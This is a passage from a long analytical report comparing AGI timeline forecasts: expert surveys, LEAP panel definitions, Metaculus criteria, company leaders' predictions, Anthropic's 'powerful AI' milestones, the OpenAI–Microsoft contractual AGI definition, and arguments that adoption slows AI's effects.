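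Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question had the instruction about disruption. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures imply about a 60% chance of avoiding a decisive delay from war, pandemics or depression, which would reduce a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 to about 30%. But such events would have to delay research for generations to move the date to 2116, so the instruction probably explains only part of the gap.

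The other difference is what respondents read first. Before they forecast FAOL, they had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Many chose computing and mathematical jobs, the category closest to their own work. Scientific and medical jobs were also common answers. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read only the words "every task".

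The averaging may widen the gap further. Some respondents answered "never", which the researchers entered as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents think one occupation will never be automated, the average curve reaches 50% only when the others average 62.5%. So if somewhat more respondents are skeptical about occupations than about tasks, the FAOL date could be many years later.

Respondents to the same survey also judged how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years estimated for HLMI than the 93 for FAOL. But areas such as speech recognition do not together cover every task, so this is weak support for the earlier date.

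### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also randomly divided respondents between two versions of each question about timing. In one, people named the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. In the other, they gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 or 40 years. Those who named years put the 50% chance 17 years away, around 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, around 2057.

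The two versions describe the same event and make the same assumptions, so the 17-year difference comes from the form of the question. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, the change that drew the most attention to the survey. The shift was still real, because both surveys used both versions and even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

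A single survey date is therefore a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, although a change between surveys with the same wording still shows which way opinion is moving. Grace and colleagues accept that such large effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts. They cite an even larger effect in another case, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question.

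Respondents were also wrong about the order in which abilities would appear. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, which they expected to happen after HLMI. An OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey.

### How much past progress depended on each input

The researchers who run this survey have also asked how much AI progress depends on its inputs. They asked respondents to imagine that the past decade had provided less of one input and to estimate how much less progress AI would have made. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the median answers:

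| Imagined change over the past decade | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half as much work by researchers | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much effort to enlarge and improve training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |

In 2023, too, respondents thought slower falls in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most. But the hardware question described a bigger change than the others, so this result is weaker support for forecasters who put compute first than it seems. If hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a given budget buys a quarter as much computing, while halving the budget leaves half as much. If one halving reduces progress to 65% of what it would have been, two halvings reduce it to about 42%. That is a loss of 58%, almost exactly what respondents estimated for hardware,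 so they may have considered a dollar of funding and a dollar saved on chips about equally valuable.

The answers also suggest that respondents thought the inputs depend on one another. The median estimates of the losses from halving each input one at a time add up to 220%, whereas they would add up to about 50% if each input contributed separately. Gundlach and his co-authors later found such a dependence in their experiments, where better algorithms brought larger gains to developers with more compute.

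The numbers deserve little weight. In 2023 an unexpectedly large number of people answered that halving an input would have either left progress unchanged or eliminated it entirely, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question. The questions are also about the past, so someone could believe that cheap hardware produced most of the progress of the 2010s and still think AGI needs a new idea.

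### LEAP's definition of AGI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month for the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs forecasting tournaments. The institute surveys superforecasters and members of the public as well.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, in the panel's eighth wave, the institute asked about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

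- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

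People who quote "AGI by 2050" from this survey usually need to adjust it, because the date applies only if the panel reaches agreement this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance of agreement gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, but 2057 is closer than 2050 to what most people mean by a median forecast.

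LEAP's target looks easier than HLMI in most respects:

| | HLMI | AGI in LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, including physical ones | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Up to five times as much |
| Availability | Feasible | On sale |
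| Judge | None named | A majority of the panel |
| Assumption behind the date | No major disruption to science | The panel agrees before 2100 |
| Central date | 2047 | 2050 |

LEAP's question does not require robots, and it allows a system that costs too much to replace most workers. Its experts also answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. Their date is still three years later, or about ten years later with the adjustment, even though these differences would lead one to expect an earlier date.

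Several differences could account for this. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI. The experts did not have to assume that science continues undisturbed, and they had to allow time for others to agree. A 90th-percentile professional may also be a higher standard than the workers HLMI respondents had in mind. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

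A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The top human performance is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the footnote sets no limit on cost. Panelists probably used the main text's definition, since it sets out the two criteria in detail, but the summary does not explain the discrepancy.

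Because the panel decides whether AGI has arrived, most of its members must also recognize it once it exists. A company might sell a qualifying system for a year or more before anyone had tested it in every office occupation. Panelists might also agree too early, based on a general impression that AI had become good enough. The institute plans to run the panel through 2028, so the panel may not exist for most of the years in the forecast.

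Experts did not treat this kind of AGI as necessary for very large effects. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would be comparable to agriculture's or greater by 2040, compared with the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 calculated above. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians. Still, many experts evidently think AI could change society that much while falling short in some occupations or without a majority of the panel calling it AGI.

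The panel has so far tended to underestimate AI progress. Tetlock and Karger report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened within about a year. In the eighth wave, the median expert expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These misses are a reason to suspect that the panel's date for AGI is too late, but they don't show that it is wrong by as much, because they concern software and mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest.

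### Shares of votes and probabilities

A dispute over an earlier LEAP question shows that readers can easily mistake a forecast of opinion for a forecast of events. In the first wave, in 2025, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

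The institute asked the experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Critics pointed out that the answers were not probabilities. An expert who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario would answer 30%, as would one who only thought 30% was the most likely share.

Suppose an expert sees a 40% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case the whole panel would choose the rapid scenario, and a 60% chance of ambiguous progress, in which case 20% would. Depending on how the expert read the question, a sensible answer could be 40% (the chance of unmistakably rapid progress), 20% (the most likely share of votes for the rapid scenario), or 52% (the expected share, 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 20%).

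By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will consider the rapid scenario the closest match. The correction matters when comparing the result with other forecasts, because a predicted share of votes cannot be converted into a probability without more information.

Critics also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that these respondents could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. Either way, the wording makes it impossible to tell people who expected the slow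 scenario from people who expected almost no progress.

The eighth wave's AGI question avoids the error about votes because the institute asked for the probability that a majority would agree. Readers still need to check summaries against the full reports. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the summary of the fifth wave, about when AI would beat superforecasters, differed greatly from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the question, since its business depends on superforecasters.

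### Whether Nick Bostrom would agree

The institute had used a human judge before, in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, when it asked participants whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 or 2100. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Participants last updated their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

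This question has no list of tasks, no limit on cost and no test. Forecasters had to predict both what AI would be able to do and what standard Bostrom would apply. Bostrom was born in 1973, so those who gave high probabilities for 2100 evidently treated his name as a stand-in for any well-informed judge.

After the tournament, the institute asked about two other events. One was AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that causes a comparably large transformation. The other was transformative AI, defined as a year in which world GDP is at least 15% above its previous peak. Hadshar, who analyzed the results with the institute, reports these medians:

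| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| AI fully substitutes for labor, or has a comparable effect, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World GDP rises 15% above its previous peak by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

Experts thought it almost twice as likely that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 as that AI would be a cheap substitute for labor by 2070, even though the second event has 20 more years to happen. Superforecasters showed the same pattern. Some of the difference may come from who answered, since at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the question about Bostrom, while 78 and 59 answered the later one about AGI and were not rewarded for accuracy. But the direction makes sense, because a philosopher could recognize AGI in a laboratory, whereas substituting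 for labor requires the system to be cheap and to cover all the work people do.

The tournament also had a much more explicit question. It asked when a single system would pass four tests:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it.
- It answers questions well across many fields of expertise.
- It solves programming problems at the level of a job interview.
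- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. Observers can check these conditions without asking anyone's opinion of AGI. But because the conditions are so specific, a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most jobs.

Hadshar put some of the superforecasters' other answers into Cotra's Biological Anchors model, leaving Cotra's estimates of the compute required unchanged. This gave about a 20% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2050, compared with roughly 46% using Cotra's own inputs. The superforecasters therefore expected affordable compute, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow more slowly than Cotra did. It has since grown much faster than Cotra expected.

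### What forecasters thought AGI would need

Teams in the tournament summarized their members' arguments, including conditions for AGI that can't be seen in the probabilities alone. Some forecasters relied on continued growth in computing power, and a few thought quantum computers might extend it. One team cited the scaling hypothesis, which holds that "no further theoretical breakthroughs are needed to build AGI". Others thought deep learning was a dead end, or that AGI would require a better understanding of how people think. Researchers were still divided along these lines in 2025, when AAAI asked them about scaling.

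One team, more careful about what a bottleneck implies, thought more compute and data probably could not overcome some obstacles, but added that AI might not have to overcome all of them for Bostrom to affirm AGI before 2100. Critics made the same objection to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Another team could not say whether war would delay or hasten AGI, since fighting might halt research but an arms race might speed it up.

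Teams also defended their numbers by citing other forecasts, including Cotra's 2022 revision, the forecasting website Metaculus and the 2022 survey by AI Impacts. This is reasonable for someone with no better evidence, but it makes later agreement among the forecasts weaker confirmation than it appears. If Cotra's estimate was wrong, some of the error would have passed into the tournament.

The summaries do not show how many forecasters held each view, or how much it changed their dates. In the eighth LEAP wave, the institute asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers could help fill this gap, but the institute's summary of the wave mentions only the question, so it gives the panel's AGI dates without the panel's reasons for them.

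Other LEAP waves covered particular obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts which cognitive limitations of AI they would still consider serious at the end of 2030. The institute built the list from panelists' earlier suggestions. Hendrycks and his co-authors tried to answer a similar question with their ten abilities, but the result here again depends on the panel's opinion instead of a test. The ninth wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

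Separate questions like these cannot show how much a condition matters for AGI. Suppose a panelist gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and strict government limits on AI a 50% chance before then. If the panelist thinks the limits would make no difference, the chance of AGI is 20% either way. If the panelist thinks they would matter a great deal, it might be 35% without them and 5% with them, which also averages 20%. To distinguish these views, the institute would have to ask for the chance of AGI twice, once assuming governments impose the limits and once assuming they don't.

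## Forecasting questions, company predictions and contracts

LEAP's experts will decide for themselves whether AGI has arrived. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when AI will pass tests specified in advance, and they earn points for accuracy. Company leaders who name a year for AGI rarely list any tests, and they face few consequences if they are wrong.

### The two Metaculus questions

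Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about "general" AI. An early version of the easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tests. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which lists four other tests.

| Question | Test | What the system must do | Position in late 2026 |
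|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize | A model passed shorter tests |
| Weakly general | Language | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Specialized models passed |
| Weakly general | Exams | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages | GPT-4 passed a similar test |
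| Weakly general | Games | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No known pass by a general model |
| General | Conversation | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio, against judges trying to expose it | No known trial |
| General | Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or an equivalent, from instructions | No known trial |
| General | Exams | Average 90% on questions from 57 subjects | Several models passed |
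| General | Coding | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a collection called APPS with its first answer | Developers rarely report it |

A single system has to pass all four tests in a question. It must also be able to explain its answers or report on its progress, so a bundle of four specialized programs doesn't qualify.

AI models passed the exam tests first. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, around the 89th percentile, although OpenAI gave it images only for the questions that needed them. OpenAI's o1 averaged more than 90% across the 57 subjects in 2024. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winograd schemas, just short of the requirement. Google had passed 90% in 2022, but with a model it had trained on examples from the same test. Newer general models would very probably pass the language and coding tests, but developers now use harder ones.

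Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. A judge with two hours can probe much further, for example by sending a photograph and returning to it an hour later. Nobody can apply the weaker question's standard directly, because the Loebner contest last took place in 2019 and no program ever won the silver prize.

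A hundred hours of *Montezuma's Revenge* is about 22 million frames. Earlier programs that explored nearly all of the first level had practiced for billions of frames. GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a general model could now explore as much of the level with much less practice, but success on those games does not satisfy the criterion.

Robotics is probably furthest behind. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the field to language models at the time of GPT-2. In its example, a model from the company Skild performed unfamiliar tasks after watching video demonstrations and scored 66% on the company's own measure of how many steps succeeded. A model given instructions in words, as the Metaculus test requires, scored 9%.

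### Passing a test without the ability

The Ferrari test requires only one successful demonstration, so a robot too unreliable to be hired for assembly work could pass it. If a robot completes the model only 5% of the time and its developer films 50 attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed, and the developer can publish that one.

Models can also pass because they have already seen the material. Walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge* describe every room, so a model that has read them could finish the game without learning much from playing it. The early version of the weaker question guarded against this by allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Metaculus has since dropped that limit, which outsiders would have found very hard to check.

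One Manifold user doubted the harder question as a whole, because a rigid model that cannot develop new abilities for itself might still pass. In the resulting market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question will not deserve to be called AGI. Very few people traded, and the user who asked will decide the outcome.

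A general system could also fail these tests. A system that refuses to pretend to be human would fail the Turing test however capable it was, and one without a robot body could not assemble the model Ferrari.

The harder question can also resolve without anyone running the tests, if the developers make a confident and credible statement that their system could pass, or if the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote that the system qualifies. A company could therefore bring the date forward by making such a statement for publicity, or delay it by keeping its best model private.

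### What the community expects

| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

In the later reading, general AI has a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. Over about a year, the median for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved by six weeks. This may be because the weaker question now depends less on progress in AI than on whether anyone runs several old tests on a single system.

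Metaculus medians have been unstable. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median for general AI once fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The community had also expected weakly general AI in January 2026, but it had not arrived by the end of that month.

Some of the movement may come from changes to the criteria. The exam test for general AI used to require at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, from March 2026, requires only the average. The old rule was harder to meet than it looked because the answer key has many errors in a few subjects, such as virology, where a model that gave the right answers would lose marks.

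The forecasts also depend on who makes them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's definition gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The Metaculus community now gives a 25% chance of general AI by around 2028.

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows AI down, but a Metaculus date does not. Metaculus users can post factors they think would change the date and vote on their importance. In the March copy, a war between China and Taiwan had 84 votes, strong US regulation had 52, and a collapse in funding for AI companies had 16. The median includes whatever chance forecasters give to such events, but readers cannot work out those chances from the median.

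Scoring gives forecasters a reason to be careful, though a weak one for distant events. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has a closing date of January 1, 2200. A user who expects AGI in 2070 will wait a long time to learn whether the forecast was good.

### "AGI 2027"

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report every October, which includes predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. Few AI forecasters keep such an open record. According to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), Benaich's team has graded 69 forecasts since 2018 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

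The latest edition has nine forecasts, one of which is, in full, "AGI 2027." The others describe events that someone could at least try to check, such as a Visa or Mastercard rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can grade the AGI forecast, the only explanation Lee (2026) found in the report was that AI is advancing very quickly.

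An earlier forecast, unlike "AGI 2027", gave figures that could be checked. The 2025 edition predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI shopping agents, and that spending on advertising to such agents would reach $5 billion. People did start to shop through agents, but the team found no evidence that either figure had been reached and recorded a miss.

The forecast's chance of being right depends almost entirely on which definition a grader chooses. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows it. The chance is a little under 25% on Metaculus's criteria for general AI. LEAP's experts, whose test covers every office occupation, put the chance at 25% only by 2039.

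Lee suggests in the report's defense that leaving out the definition might be honest, since nobody agrees on one and the result depends on which one is used. But Benaich could have named two or three definitions and given a forecast for each.

Two of the other forecasts resemble conditions that researchers have proposed for AGI. One is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade, which would be evidence of continual learning. The other is that an autonomous team of AIs will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on models, given equal time and compute. Lee expects both to be hard to grade, because companies measure failure differently and nobody has said who would judge the research. Even so, their grades will be more informative than the grade for "AGI 2027".

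### Dates from company leaders

By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. Company leaders have since given more dates, for events that differ a great deal:

| Person | Date | What would exist | Stated proviso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | About a 50% chance by 2030 | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | It may take one or two more breakthroughs |
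| Sam Altman, OpenAI | By March 2028 | A "legitimate AI researcher" | OpenAI may fail to meet this goal |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By the end of 2026 | AGI, with no agreed test | xAI must expand its infrastructure |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Between February and August 2027 | AI at human level on most professional tasks | None |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | More likely 2027 than 2028 | AI that could improve itself without people | None |

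The dates for Hassabis, Musk and Suleyman come from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Altman's date is a company target for automating research, not a date for AGI. Hassabis's condition matters most for the date because it makes AGI depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

Musk first predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026, and at Davos in January 2026 specified the end of that year, which is now less than four weeks away. He made the prediction conditional on xAI's infrastructure but did not say how much xAI would need. This weakens the prediction, because if AGI does not appear, he can say that xAI expanded too slowly.

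According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), Clark had earlier argued that creativity would determine how fast AI could improve itself, and that AI had not yet shown much of it. He changed his forecast because AI had since produced mathematics that looked creative, and because Claude Opus 5.5 had beaten a baseline set by human experts on the TasteVal benchmark, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. TasteVal measured how well AI designed experiments and interpreted results on eight problems. It did not test how well AI chooses which problem to work on, which may be the more creative part of research.

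The reliability of such dates depends on which predictions one counts. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five predictions and found that only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The site chose these five for their prominence, so they are weak evidence about leaders in general. Todd's broader review found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

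### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It uses the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for weeks. The company could run millions of copies of such an AI, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

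The description is detailed, but it does not say what work the system could take over. Ryan Greenblatt tried to settle this in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which he wrote in late 2025 for Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit. He inferred that powerful AI could do three things:

- It could do all or virtually all AI research and development, at least as fast as people do it now.
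- In most relevant fields, it could do virtually all the scientific work that a given company's staff can do remotely.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt proposed counting the prediction as failed if AI clearly could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. Anthropic had not given a probability either. Some of its statements suggested more than 50% and others closer to 25%, so he assumed about 50%. His own estimate was 6%.

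Those two numbers determine how much the outcome should change anyone's mind. An observer who starts with equal trust in both forecasters should put about 65% on Greenblatt's view if powerful AI does not arrive in time (0.94 / (0.94 + 0.50)), and about 11% if it does (0.06 / (0.06 + 0.50)). A miss would therefore be mild evidence against Anthropic's way of forecasting, while a success would be strong evidence for it.

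Greenblatt did not want to wait until 2027 to learn which it was. Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so he worked out what would have to happen along the way. He took the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario and compressed it to 60% of its length:

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
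| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given | Does all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given | Does all or virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not given | Meets the definition of powerful AI |

He thought this schedule far too fast. He guessed that AI's time horizon on real engineering work inside a company is about half what METR measures on its test tasks. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, so by his estimate the June milestone required a METR time horizon of about 160 hours at a 50% success rate. On the existing trend, that horizon would reach 16 hours by the end of the year.

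AI does not appear to have reached the December 2026 milestone. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the measured work on model development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and Benaich notes that researchers still set the tasks and supervised. To reach the milestone, AI would have had to take over nearly all the remaining engineering in the four months after August.

The pace of research is closer to the schedule. In Kwa's model, the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and his co-authors attribute to AI requires at least 4.5 times as much research labor, which is close to the fivefold speedup in the September milestone. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt's figure covers only engineers and METR's estimate is very uncertain.

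Greenblatt also underestimated progress. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The trend he relied on implied a time horizon of three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year, but the Mythos preview had reached that by May.

Anthropic's date is probably too early, but perhaps by less than a year. Most of the methods that Lifland and his co-authors used date the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher to the second half of 2027, and powerful AI would have to be at least that capable. Until he changed his mind in October, Clark also thought self-improving AI was more likely in 2028 than in 2027. An AI that could do all AI research would be able to improve itself, so he is very unlikely to have expected powerful AI, in Greenblatt's sense, by early 2027.

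### AGI as a term in a contract

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's license would not cover AGI and that OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had built it.

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition in 2023. Under that definition, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

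Profit is a poor measure of what AI can do. A model that brings in $50 billion a year and costs $45 billion a year to run would take 20 years to make $100 billion in profit. If cheaper chips halved the running cost, the same model would take less than four years. If a rival released an equally good model and prices fell, it might never reach $100 billion. A company could also pass the threshold with a system that does only a few lucrative tasks well.

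OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a more conventional company. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI.

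Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft was a suitable judge of whether AGI had been achieved, because OpenAI would have benefited from declaring it early and Microsoft from delaying the declaration. The panel addressed this conflict of interest, but the companies did not say in their announcement what standard the panel would apply. The arrangement resembled the LEAP question but lacked LEAP's definition, and billions of dollars depended on the panel's decision.

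In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the most valuable consequence of declaring AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

A technical condition for AGI, such as enough compute or a method for continual learning, must be met before AGI can exist, and companies cannot waive it by agreement. The contractual trigger determined only who would be paid and who could use the technology, and the companies rewrote it twice in about six months. Before those changes, anyone predicting when AGI would end Microsoft's share of the revenue had to forecast the negotiations as well as the technology.

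## Whether wide deployment is part of the condition

The profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on in 2023 would have made commercial use part of the definition of AGI. Most forecasters leave use out of their definitions, but many still treat it as a cause of AGI, because revenue from today's models helps AI companies pay for the next ones.

If a definition of AGI requires wide use, slow adoption postpones AGI even after somebody has built a capable enough system. If developers need revenue and experience from earlier models to build that system, slow adoption also postpones AGI under definitions that require only capability.

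| Forecast | Does the target require wide use? | How use could bring the date forward |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Yes, by 2043 | Many copies learn from real work |
| World GDP 15% above its previous peak | Yes, in effect | Not specified |
| HLMI and full automation of labor | No | Not specified |
| LEAP's AGI | No, but it must be on sale | Not specified |
| Epoch AI and Todd on growth to 2030 | No | Revenue persuades investors to pay for chips |
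| AI Futures Project | No | Revenue pays for chips, and use inside AI companies speeds up research |

Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. Its date of 2116 is therefore an estimate of when full automation will be feasible, and it leaves out the time businesses would take to adopt AI.

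### What slows each stage

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), argues that AI's effects depend more on adoption than on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into applications. Adoption is the decision to use an application, and diffusion is the wider change in organizations, laws and habits that lets people make full use of it. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage:

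| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Capable models may still be unreliable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
| Diffusion | Highly personalized software | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms |

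A benchmark score is evidence about the first stage only. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions. Reliability is a separate problem. The health software company Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to a passage of the essay quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft.

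Safety concerns limit adoption most in work where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine or driving. Even after many people adopt a tool, employers may have to reorganize jobs before it saves much time, and lawmakers may have to decide who is liable when it fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities. It also depends partly on choices they recommend. As *Lab vs. Life* points out, they expect people to keep supervising AI because unsupervised systems would be unreliable and unsafe, and they argue that regulation should reinforce that supervision. If companies handed over control more readily, the effects could come sooner. The AI Futures Project instead assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the two forecasts differ partly because they assume different choices.

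### Electric motors in American factories

The essay's main historical precedent is the electrification of factories. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. In 1900, steam engines still provided about 80% of the power for machinery. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites figures from the economist Paul David showing that electric motors provided less than 5% that year and that only 3% of homes had electric light. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and provided about 78% of the power for machinery in 1929.

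A steam-powered factory had one central engine, which turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

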